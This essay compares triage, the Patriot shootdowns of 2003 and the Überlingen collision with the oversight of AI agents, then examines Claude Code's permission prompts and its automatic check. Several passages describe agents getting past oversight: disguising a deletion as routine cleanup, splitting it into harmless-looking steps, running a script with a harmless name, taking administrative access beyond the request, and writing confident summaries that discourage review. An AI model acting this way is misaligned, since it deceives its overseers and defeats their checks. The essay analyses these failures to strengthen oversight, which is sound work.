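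Delegating more to an AI helps only if it decides well. When two answers are equally defensible, a medic can reasonably prefer an AI that shares the medic's values. But most triage errors are about facts, such as whether a patient is bleeding internally, and an AI that shares the medic's priorities may be just as likely to miss the bleeding. The medic also loses disagreements that might have prompted a second look. An AI should not copy all of a medic's priorities. For example, the First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order of treatment, so the AI should not favour the medic's own unit.

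### Sorting a queue of agent actions

An overseer with a hundred requests waiting has much the same problem as the ambulance crew. If the overseer reads them in order of arrival, a dangerous one could sit unread until the time to decide on it runs out. A quick first sort could use a few cues visible in the proposed command, such as whether it deletes data, can be undone or affects people outside the company. In the password case, the overseer would use these cues to select the request for close reading, without first settling whether the leak was real.

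Overseers sorting an AI's requests should also accept more false alarms than misses, because reading a harmless request closely takes a few minutes, while passing a harmful one as minor could destroy the company's database. Harmful requests are rare, so most of the requests flagged for close reading will be harmless, just as most of the patients whom the Dutch crews ranked as serious were not seriously ill or hurt. But if too many requests are flagged, the reviewers fall behind, as Waymo's remote staff did during a blackout in San Francisco, and the harmful requests wait too.

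Requests can also change category while they wait. Deleting a backup is minor while the original exists but serious once the original is gone. Software could therefore re-rank waiting requests whenever the systems they affect change. Most actions do no harm while on hold, which gives overseers an advantage over ambulance crews. Untreated patients usually get worse, so a doctor can rarely put off every doubtful case until there is time to examine it.

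The comparison fails on one important point because an agent writes its own request, while a patient who is bleeding badly cannot make the colour return to his fingernail any faster. If the agent's training rewarded finished tasks, it may have learned to describe a deletion as routine cleanup, or to divide it into steps that each look minor. A patient who wanted faster treatment would exaggerate an injury, which leads to overtriage, but an agent's action gets through faster if it looks harmless, which leads to undertriage, the more important error to avoid. The first sort should therefore ignore the agent's description and rely on what software can check, such as which permissions the command needs and which system it would change. The text of the command is not always enough, because it may only run a script that the agent wrote earlier and gave a harmless name.

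## Patriot batteries and airliner collision warnings

In triage, the person applying the rules can also look at the patient. In an air-defence battery or a cockpit, a computer applies the rules to objects miles away, and people have a minute or less to accept or reject the result. In Iraq in 2003, crews of the US Army's Patriot system, which fires missiles at incoming missiles and aircraft, accepted false classifications and shot down two allied aircraft. Over the German town of Überlingen in 2002, an airliner's crew followed an air traffic controller instead of the automatic warning in the cockpit, and the airliner collided with a cargo aircraft. These cases seem to support opposite conclusions about whether people should trust the computer.

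### One minute to judge a symbol

Late on 22 March 2003, a British Tornado jet was returning to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew nearby was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared on the radar display, indicating that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters, was coming directly at the battery. The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, and both people in the Tornado died.

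According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, the Patriot crew followed the rules of engagement in force. The Patriot's computer classified objects by their flight path and other characteristics. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered the many types available worldwide, and were so broad that a Tornado descending to land met them. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

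The battery also sent the Tornado an electronic "friend or foe" signal and got no reply. The aircraft's equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that set off no warning in the cockpit. A missing reply was already one of the computer's criteria for a hostile missile, so it gave the crew no independent reason to fire.

Better evidence did not reach the battery. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted identification code, but nobody had loaded the codes the battery needed to read it. A power failure might have stopped that signal too, but the inquiry counted the missing codes as a contributing factor. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could therefore reach headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery, and could not see the wider picture of the airspace.

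Waiting might have helped, because the inquiry found that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and they had practised on generic threats rather than on false alarms. The crew also had to guess how long they could safely wait, since a real missile would have kept coming. A display that counted down to the last moment when they could fire and still intercept a missile would have made a short wait much easier to choose.

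### A good record against real missiles

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a substantial success. Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. Eight engagements clearly succeeded, and the ninth probably did.

During the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With some 60 Patriot units deployed, the batteries had millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft. They shot down two, or about one for every 20,000 sorties. Those two still made up 18% of the war's 11 engagements, which is an example of the base-rate effect described earlier.

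The nine successes show that Patriot seldom missed a real ballistic missile. They are much weaker evidence that a track labelled as a missile really was one, which is what the crews had to judge. None of the nine involved an anti-radiation missile, so they are even weaker evidence about the label on the Tornado.

The Defense Science Board noted that the identification equipment had also performed badly in many training exercises, and was puzzled that this had never led to a thorough repair. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of military accidents, uses the Patriot shootdowns as one of four cases for a theory that traces such accidents back to the way armed forces develop and buy software.

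### Action that proceeds unless someone stops it

Patriot has two modes. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops the engagement. The operator can also abort a missile in flight.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked with Patriot for more than 35 years. In *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), he explains that the engineers adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system meant to destroy nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where objects are more numerous and harder to tell apart. Early studies suggested the automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft, and the first instructions told crews not to use it. But people are too slow to manage every step of shooting down a ballistic missile, so the Army used automatic mode against Iraqi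 Scud missiles in 1991. Hawley thinks the apparent success made the Army complacent.

When a system acts unless someone stops it, an operator may stay silent because the target is plainly hostile or because the display is confusing. Silence is therefore poor evidence that firing is right. Whoever sets the default should estimate in what share of unanswered cases the default action is likely to be harmful. That share is probably higher than among all cases, since people answer clear ones faster.

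Suppose a real missile would kill ten people and firing at a friendly aircraft would kill two. By the expected-loss rule, automatic firing is better than automatic refusal as long as fewer than 83% (10 in 12) of the unanswered tracks are friendly. Only 18% of Patriot's engagements in Iraq hit friendly aircraft, so with these invented death tolls, automatic firing would have been easy to justify. But this comparison overstates the case for automatic firing, because a missile may land where it kills nobody, and a commander can use automatic firing for one kind of threat and require approval for the rest.

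The British inquiry says the Patriot crew launched the missile at the Tornado themselves, while Hawley blames both shootdowns on the Army's reliance on automatic mode. The difference may have mattered little in practice. Hawley argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, and a crew that has learned to trust the display and has one minute to decide will approve what it shows, a tendency called automation bias.

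### "Bring your launchers to ready"

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. They left the system in automatic mode but had the batteries put their launchers on standby so they could not fire. Then electromagnetic interference produced a false track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile. The officer in charge at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready."

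Hawley believes the officer only wanted to prepare for a launch, and either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. The first available launcher fired. Since there was no ballistic missile to hit, the interceptor's own seeker found a US Navy F-18, and the pilot died.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley calls this hindsight bias and thinks the crew never knew for certain that they had fired at an F-18. The arrangement was also dangerous, because a single order both ended standby and removed the second look.

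An engineer could make the same mistake with a software agent. Suppose the engineer stops the agent by withdrawing its access to a database but leaves a queue of approved commands in place. Restoring access so that the agent can prepare a report would also let those commands run. It would be safer if the agent had to ask for approval again after the stop was lifted.

### What changed afterwards

After the second shootdown, the Air Force took away the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. They needed permission for each engagement, but a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to get it. Hawley writes that this took Patriot out of the fight. No more ballistic missiles came, so nobody found out what harm the new rule would have done. The Air Force still held the authority to fire when he wrote in 2017.

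The Army also added oversight of decisions to fire. It put incidents like those in Iraq into its training and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. But it did not substantially lengthen the training, and operators still moved on before they became proficient. Similar mistakes still occurred in tests of new software, especially when a test departed from its script.

A general asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley considers it unrealistic to expect people to watch an automated system closely for hours and then step in correctly within a minute.

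The Defense Science Board wanted more operator control, a repaired identification system, better links between air defences, and protected corridors for returning aircraft. The British commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended that every aircraft test its identification equipment with a control authority after take-off, and that the cockpit warn of every kind of failure. These two measures would help even if the Patriot operator were no better at judging the display, because the display would be wrong less often.

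### Fifty seconds over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner from Moscow and a Boeing cargo aircraft from Bergamo were flying at about 36,000 feet on crossing routes. One controller in Zurich was responsible for both. His colleague had gone to rest, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. Technical work had disabled the main telephone lines and the visual conflict warning on his screen. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger two minutes before the collision and tried eleven times to call him but could not get through.

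*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigation agency, the BFU, reconstructs what followed. The spoken warnings came from each aircraft's Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS).

| Time | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS: "Traffic, traffic" | TCAS: "Traffic, traffic" |
| 21:34:49 | Controller begins telling the crew to descend quickly | |
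| 21:34:56 | Crew starts to descend; TCAS: "Climb, climb" | TCAS: "Descend, descend" |
| 21:34:58 | | Pilot switches off the autopilot and descends |
| 21:34:59 | Copilot points out the order to climb; the instructor replies that the controller is guiding them down | |
| 21:35:03 | Controller repeats the instruction | |
| 21:35:10 | | TCAS: "Increase descent" |
| 21:35:19 | | Crew reports the descent, but the controller does not hear it |
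| 21:35:24 | TCAS: "Increase climb"; the copilot points it out again | |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people on the two aircraft died. The controller would have had to order the descent a minute earlier to keep the required distance between the aircraft. Once he saw the Tupolev descending, he thought the problem was solved and turned back to a delayed Airbus on another screen.

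### Why obeying on one side only is dangerous

TCAS works independently of controllers. It sends signals to nearby aircraft, and their transponders reply with their altitude. Every second, the computer recalculates how soon each aircraft will reach its closest point. At the altitude of this collision, it alerts the crew 48 seconds before that point and orders a climb or descent 35 seconds before it, if the aircraft would pass too close.

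When both aircraft have the system, their computers coordinate so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". The Boeing was about 50 feet lower than the Tupolev, so its crew was told to descend to keep the aircraft from crossing each other's path. The system relies on each pilot starting the manoeuvre within five seconds and reaching a vertical speed of 1,500 feet a minute.

At 1,500 feet per minute, an aircraft climbs or descends 750 feet in 30 seconds. If both crews obey their orders for that long, one climbing and the other descending, they add about 1,500 feet of vertical separation. If one crew obeys and the other stays level, they add about 750 feet. If one crew obeys an order to descend and the other descends too, they add none.

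The controller's instruction could have prevented the collision by itself. If the Boeing had stayed at its original height, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it. The TCAS warnings could also have worked if both crews had followed them. The aircraft collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS.

Over Überlingen, TCAS could not resolve the conflict when only one crew followed its orders. TCAS can reverse its orders, but only if the aircraft are already more than 100 feet apart in the new direction, among other conditions. The designers wanted to prevent frequent reversals, which would have reduced pilots' trust in the system. The two aircraft descended at almost the same rate and stayed too close in height to meet the condition. Instead of reversing its orders, TCAS told the Boeing, which was already descending as ordered, to descend faster.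 Fourteen seconds later, it told the Tupolev, which was descending against its orders, to climb faster.

### Why the Tupolev's crew descended

The instructor in command of the Tupolev received two conflicting orders seven seconds apart, and his crew had already started to carry out the controller's when the second came. The investigators found his choice understandable from his point of view. He may not have known that TCAS normally gives the other aircraft the opposite order. The controller did not know about either aircraft's warning, because TCAS did not send its orders to the ground.

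The crew had no clear rule for a conflict between TCAS and a controller. The Tupolev's operating manual prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS order, but it also described visual lookout and the controller's instructions as the most important means of avoiding collisions. The manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a "backup" to air traffic control, and international rules left the choice of action to the pilot's best judgement. The operating manual did clearly give the terrain warning system priority over TCAS.

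The two crews had also trained differently. The Boeing's pilots had practised TCAS warnings in a simulator, and they began to respond within two seconds. The Tupolev's pilots had learned the theory and become familiar with the equipment on the ground, but had never practised in a simulator. According to their airline, they had never received a real warning either.

The Tupolev's crew had spotted the Boeing before the warning, but this did not save them either. The controller mistakenly told them to look to the right when it was on their left, and during the descent the navigator said that the Boeing would pass beneath them.

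### The priority rule, and how often pilots follow it

Three months after the collision, the BFU asked the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, to require pilots to obey TCAS orders whether a contrary instruction came before, during or after them. Under the present rule, as OPSGROUP summarises it, a pilot must follow the order unless a greater danger, such as terrain or a stall, threatens the aircraft. The controller remains responsible for keeping aircraft apart until the pilot follows a TCAS order. Procedures already in force in 2002 barred controllers from trying to change an aircraft's path once its pilot had reported a TCAS manoeuvre.

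Pilots often fail to follow the rule correctly. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), of the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, assessed compliance using radar recordings that covered nine million flight hours in the busiest part of European airspace. Their article on the study, *What's Going On Up There?*, classifies only 38% of TCAS orders as followed. In 58% of cases, pilots did not follow the order or flew in the opposite direction. IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a joint reminder from the federations of pilots and controllers, puts the share who manoeuvred the opposite way at 34%.

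Such low compliance is more dangerous when two crews depend on each other. If each crew independently followed the order 38% of the time and did the opposite 34% of the time, both would follow it in about 14% of encounters. In about 26%, one would follow it while the other did the opposite, as happened over Überlingen. This is only a rough illustration, since sometimes only one aircraft has TCAS, and two crews in the same encounter may not err independently.

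Many of the failures may also be less serious than they sound. Compliance was much better 12 seconds after the order, though pilots were still flying almost a third of orders incorrectly. However, FlightGlobal reports that compliance with plain "climb" and "descend" orders never exceeded 30%, and that up to 22% of reactions to them were in the opposite direction. EUROCONTROL acknowledged that the study could not directly show whether these responses made flying less safe. The study also did not examine pilots' reasons, according to *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data*.

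The results are evidence against relying on a written rule alone. Airbus offers one autopilot function that helps crews carry out TCAS orders and another that reduces the number of orders in crowded airspace. Both reduce what the pilot must get right in a few seconds.

### Why neither machine nor person always deserves priority

An overseer who always trusted the machine would have fired at the Tornado. The opposite rule, always trusting the person, would have meant following the controller's instruction over Überlingen. Four features of the situation are a better guide than either rule.

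| | The Tornado | The Tupolev |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier evidence about the machine | Good against ballistic missiles, poor for telling aircraft from threats | Good, if pilots responded correctly |
| Evidence besides the machine's | Almost none | An instruction from a controller who did not know of the warnings |
| Harm of ignoring a true warning | A missile strike on the battery | A collision |
| Harm of obeying a false warning | Two deaths | An unnecessary climb |
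| Need to coordinate | Little at the moment of firing | The other crew was acting on the matching order |

Earlier testing counts as evidence only if it covered the task the system is now doing. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Bulletin 1* reports that safety studies confirmed a significant benefit from TCAS, but found that poor responses by pilots would seriously reduce it. Those studies covered the job TCAS was doing over Überlingen. Patriot's successes against ballistic missiles did not test whether it could recognise a friendly jet coming in to land without a working identification signal.

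Independent evidence can justify overruling a machine, but only if it is good enough. The controller's radar picture was independent of TCAS, but it refreshed only every 12 seconds, while TCAS recalculated every second. The Patriot crew had no independent evidence. A link to another radar or to headquarters could have given them a reason to doubt the symbol on their display.

Old information is dangerous whether a person or a machine relies on it. During the US-Israeli war on Iran in 2026, a strike on a school in Minab killed about 120 children. Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, Maven, reportedly helped the US military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds, although many people can review targets at once. According to press reports citing US officials, outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI were to blame for the school strike.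 Palantir denies fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so AI's role remains unsettled. If the intelligence was out of date, a reviewer who checked the target only against the same records would probably have approved it too.

How much evidence an overseer needs before acting depends on the harm from acting wrongly and the harm from wrongly holding back. If a collision is a million times as bad as an unnecessary climb, a pilot should obey a TCAS warning to climb even if only about one such warning in a million is real. For a Patriot crew, either mistake can be grave. If a missile strike on the battery and the loss of a friendly aircraft are equally bad, the crew should fire only when the track is more likely than not to be a missile. An AI agent's request to block a suspicious login for ten minutes is more like the climb, because a mistake would do little harm,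 while a request to delete the account is more like the launch.

Coordination can outweigh a well-founded doubt. A pilot who suspects that TCAS has chosen the worse direction still has to consider that the other crew is probably obeying the matching order. Software agents can depend on one another in the same way. Suppose one agent replaces a database password while a second gives the new password to every program that needs it. An overseer who distrusts the second agent and stops only that one will cut those programs off. The agents need a single control that stops both, and the people who run them have to decide in advance whose order takes priority in an emergency.

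## Permission prompts in Claude Code

Developers who use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, may have to answer its requests for permission hundreds of times a day, whereas Patriot crews and airline pilots seldom have to answer a machine's warning. Almost all of the requests are harmless, but approving a single bad one could delete a company's data or publish its secrets.

Claude Code works on files and runs commands on a developer's computer. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), it can read the files in its project freely but needs the user's permission to edit a file or run a command. The user can approve, refuse, or tell it to stop asking about that kind of command. By default, the edit or command waits until the user answers.

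The prompt usually shows the command as a single line of code. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* finds that most approval prompts in commercial products do this, and that the line gives the user less information than a plan or a before-and-after view of a file would. The line names the program that will run but does not list the files that will change. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) traces 105 of 290 reported incidents partly to how users review agents' actions. In 80 of these reports the user had chosen to approve everything automatically, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information to decide sensibly.

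### Accepted commands and rejected plans

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for a whole piece of work.

A high approval rate does not prove that people are careless, because if 2 in 1,000 requests are dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.8% of them. People's efforts to avoid the prompts are more informative. Approval fatigue can also lead people to turn the prompts off altogether. By Anthropic's figures, 62% of users have at some point turned them off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that can do the most damage. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts off.

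The 39% is also weak evidence of careful safety review. A plan is written in ordinary language, comes before the agent has done any work, and is easy to change. Some users will reject a plan because it is dangerous, but others will reject it because they prefer a different design.

Reviewing plans and reviewing actions also catch different mistakes. A user can see from a plan that the agent has misunderstood the job. But as *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out, someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of a later command. For example, a plan to delete old test data may be sensible, but the command that carries it out may name the customer database. Reading the plan takes a few minutes per job, while reading every command takes attention all day, so it makes sense for a person to review the plan and for software to do at least part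 of the command checking.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic tested how well people check commands by hiring 1,053 testers through a research company. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the prompt didn't run that command, because only the text had changed. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its automatic check.

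| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the check caught 89.0%. If either could have stopped a command, together they would have caught 943, or 89.6%. Adding a person to the check would therefore have raised the catch rate by only 0.6 percentage points.

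The testers stopped 6 of the 116 commands that the check allowed. At their overall catch rate, they would have stopped about 16 if their catches had been unrelated to the check's. They probably stopped fewer because some commands looked harmless to both. If 2 in 1,000 requests are dangerous, a user who pays as little attention as the testers would have to answer about 88,000 prompts to stop one dangerous command that the check had allowed. At five seconds per prompt, that would take about 120 hours.

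The testers also got worse as they went on, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% of those after 50 or more prompts. The check's rate stayed level. The decline fits approval fatigue, but people who click quickly see more prompts, so the late commands may also have gone mostly to the least careful testers. Fatigue explains only a small part of the result, because even fresh testers missed about five in six.

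The study has other weaknesses. Anthropic was testing its own product, and it benefits if customers let agents run for longer. The testers had nothing at stake, since a mistake could not damage their own work. Because each tester saw only one dangerous command, the study cannot show whether a few people were always careful or most were occasionally careful. The sample is large enough to put the average catch rate in this situation between about 12% and 16%, but a developer guarding a real database might do much better. That developer would need a catch rate more than six times the testers' to match the check.

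In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post about the announcement, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that constant approval prompts do not lead to safe behaviour. But he points out that the check still let 11% of the commands through, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about deliberate attacks.

### How the automatic check works

Anthropic calls the check auto mode. It became the default on several individual and team plans in August 2026, and by 12 November it was the default for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). In auto mode, a command runs unless the check blocks it, instead of waiting for somebody to approve it as it would with ordinary prompts.

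Auto mode first applies fixed rules that allow routine actions, including those that cannot change anything, such as searching a file. Users can add their own rules, but auto mode ignores any broad enough to allow practically every command. Shell commands, web requests and other actions that could do more harm go to an AI model. A fast filter first gives a yes-or-no answer, under instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the model reasons step by step about what the action would do and whether the user authorised it.

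The model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot argue for a bad action. It also removes the results that tools return, because a web page or file may contain planted instructions. When Anthropic left both in, the check did worse on real cases of agents overreaching. A version that received only the agent's actions missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. These results support the earlier suggestion that whoever sorts an agent's requests should ignore how the agent describes them.

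In one case at Anthropic, a user asked for read-only access to billing records, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control. The check compared the action with the request, found the mismatch, and blocked the action. The session continues after a block like this. The agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the job.

### How often the check is wrong

In March 2026 Anthropic published error rates from three sets of cases: 10,000 real actions from its staff's sessions, the 52 real cases of overreach mentioned earlier, and 1,000 invented attempts to send data to outsiders.

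| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overreaching actions missed | Invented data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter followed by slower judgement | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slower judgement prevents most needless blocks but misses more dangerous actions. If 2 in 1,000 actions are dangerous, it lets through one more dangerous action for about every 390 needless blocks it prevents. That tradeoff is good for everyday coding, where a needless block usually means the agent has to try again, but bad for a command that might destroy the only copy of a database. For such commands, a company could skip the slower judgement and have a person review whatever the fast filter flags.

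The sample had only 52 real cases, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. A vague request to tidy something up, for example, does not authorise a permanent deletion.

Anthropic has since changed the check so that it never approves sending code or secrets to outsiders. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. It also now checks whether a code repository is public or private before the agent uploads anything. Before a command that could discard unsaved work runs, the check receives information about what would be lost.

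Apollo Research tested the check with invented attacks before and after some of these changes, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had used some of those attacks to improve the check. On a separate set that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

Another outside company, Trajectory Labs, ran 72 scenarios ten times each to see whether planted instructions could take over the agent. None of the attacks succeeded in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with the check switched off. Because the models already resisted nearly all the attacks without the check, this test can hardly show how much the check adds.

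Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode and may have done so according to the task. The percentages also depend on which sessions were flagged. If the safety systems raised more false alarms in auto mode, its percentage would be lower even if the amount of harm were the same.

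### Independent tests

Anthropic paid for or conducted all of those tests. The check has done worse in tests by outsiders. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested it in April on 128 tasks whose target, extent or risk was left deliberately unclear. It missed 81.0% of the actions that went too far. Among the actions that reached the AI model, it missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. Ji and colleagues say this does not contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the tasks were very different. The test also came before the changes Anthropic described in August. The results show how much the miss rate depends on whether the user has said clearly what the agent may do.

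*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 682 development tasks in which a careless agent would cause harm. Harm occurred in 14.8% of tasks with auto mode and 19.7% without any approval. Both the agent and the check used models from companies other than Anthropic, and the run without approval took place outside Claude Code. The comparison is therefore better evidence about this type of check than about the product as Anthropic sells it.

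Wu and colleagues argue that such checks fail because they have no information about what a command will do, and that making them stricter would not help. Their system runs each command in a sealed copy of the workspace, then gives an AI model a short report of what changed. When they used it inside Claude Code in place of the built-in check, harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0% of tasks. In another test, they paired each dangerous task with a harmless one in which the command looked identical. Their model blocked 61.8% of the harmless tasks without the report and 1.0% with it.

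People did better in tests run outside Anthropic than Anthropic's own testers did. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, volunteers who saw an ordinary approval prompt caught 45% of unsafe requests. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the user's request. The published counts imply that people who decided on every action blocked about 60% of the actions that went too far and an automated reviewer blocked about 54%, a difference that could easily be chance.

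Rules written in advance did worst, at about 40%. The participants had chosen "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves, and they approved most of the actions they should have refused.

Both studies used short sessions in which a large share of the requests were bad. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many routine ones, which is much closer to a developer's working day. The gap fits with people tending to miss things they rarely see, though the studies also differed in their tasks and participants.

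### Repairing the prompt instead

Mitchell and colleagues draw a different lesson from approval fatigue. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because people who leave their work to an agent lose the skill and attention they need to notice its mistakes. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this irony of automation in 1983. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that companies should fix the overseer's job, which current products make needlessly hard by having the same person do their own work and supervise the agent. On this view, the testers' 13.6% reflects how bad the prompt is, and we can infer little from it about how well people could do with a better one.

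Some proposed fixes change how or when the user decides. A user might record a view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or answer a question such as what evidence would change their mind. The agent could also finish a unit of work and present all the changes for review together, replacing dozens of prompts with one. Other proposed fixes are for the workplace, including regular breaks, taking turns at reviewing and practising the work without AI. Employers could also plant known errors to find out when a reviewer needs a rest, and make sure that the person who approves an action does not benefit from it.

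Mitchell and colleagues also warn that if companies train agents on users' approvals, the agents may learn to write confident summaries that discourage a closer look. This is because tired users approve whatever is easy to skim.

They also agree that displays matter, but argue that no display can make up for hours of tedious reviewing. Interviews with software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) support this. Several of them skipped the agent's reasoning or gave up on it because it took too much time or attention.

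Their paper argues for these repairs but does not measure how well they work together. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* tested one of the repairs, a better approval screen, by giving each of four versions to 20 people.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
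| Exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full history | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Better information clearly helped, but the extra gain from arranging it well could be due to chance. The best screen cut unsafe approvals by more than half, but it took users twice as long as the ordinary prompt and they found it much more demanding. If the same percentages held when only 2 in 1,000 requests were unsafe, then for every 1,600 or so requests, the screen would prevent one unsafe approval and lead users to refuse about 95 more harmless requests. A product should therefore use this kind of screen only for the few actions that could do serious damage.

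*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, a paper mostly by Microsoft researchers, reports less encouraging results from three user studies, each with 12 participants using a web-browsing agent. In the first study, participants used the existing display, which lists the agent's steps. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong, most often because the agent had guessed the price for a child. Only half of the people in those cases noticed the guess.

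The second study compared three ways of summarising the agent's work. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of its steps, and 65% when shown a list of what a correct answer required and what the agent had assumed. The tasks differed between the displays, so this is only suggestive evidence that the list works better. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. People reviewing a plan may likewise approve a bad one because its steps seem reasonable.

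The third study built the list into the full record of the agent's work, with links to the evidence. People who found an error took 230 seconds on average, down from 271 with the old display. Accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1%, or two more correct judgements out of 48. But when people wrongly accepted an answer, their confidence averaged 4.8 out of 7, up from 3.6. The researchers suspect that a column of green ticks may have reassured them.

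With so few judgements, the study could have missed a real improvement in accuracy. Participants could also use the web to do the tasks themselves, which may have narrowed the difference between the displays. The study therefore does not refute Mitchell and colleagues, who never expected a better display to be enough. It shows that a company should judge a new approval screen by how many known errors people catch with it, because the new display would have looked like a clear success if judged by speed and confidence.

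### Reviewing high-stakes changes yourself

Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production systems, which customers depend on. In its tester study, answering the ordinary permission prompt added almost nothing to the automatic check, so the study gives this advice little support if "review" means answering that prompt. But the study did not test a developer who knows the system and spends several minutes judging one important change.

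The value of the advice depends on how much such a developer would catch. Suppose 1% of production changes are harmful, the check misses 11% of those, and a careful reviewer catches half of what it misses. The reviewer would then prevent one harmful change for about every 1,800 changes reviewed. At five minutes per review, that would take about 150 hours, a reasonable amount of time to spend to save a customer database. A reviewer who caught only 5% of what the check missed, like Anthropic's testers, would need about 1,500 hours.

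Some developers who should review most carefully may not do so. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed developers who use coding agents, 32% of whom worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. These developers reported approving actions without close review more often than other developers did, for six of the seven types of action in the survey. Even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote for them, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review.

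A company that wants to follow Anthropic's advice should therefore make the review a separate task. The reviewer could start from a report of what the command did in a sealed copy, like the one Wu and colleagues gave their model. The reviewer should not treat the automatic check's approval as evidence that the change is safe, since the purpose of the review is to find what the check missed.

### When the check keeps blocking

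If the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If no user is present, it stops.

Three consecutive blocks are a useful signal, because at a false alarm rate of 0.4%, three unrelated false alarms would almost never happen in a row. Either the agent keeps trying to do something dangerous, or the check keeps making the same mistake about the task. The user is well placed to tell which, because most of the misses that Anthropic examined were about what the user had agreed to, which the user knows better than any software.

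The limit of 20 is less informative, because at the same false alarm rate an agent that did nothing wrong would reach it after about 5,000 actions. In a very long session, reaching the limit may only show that the agent has done a lot of work.

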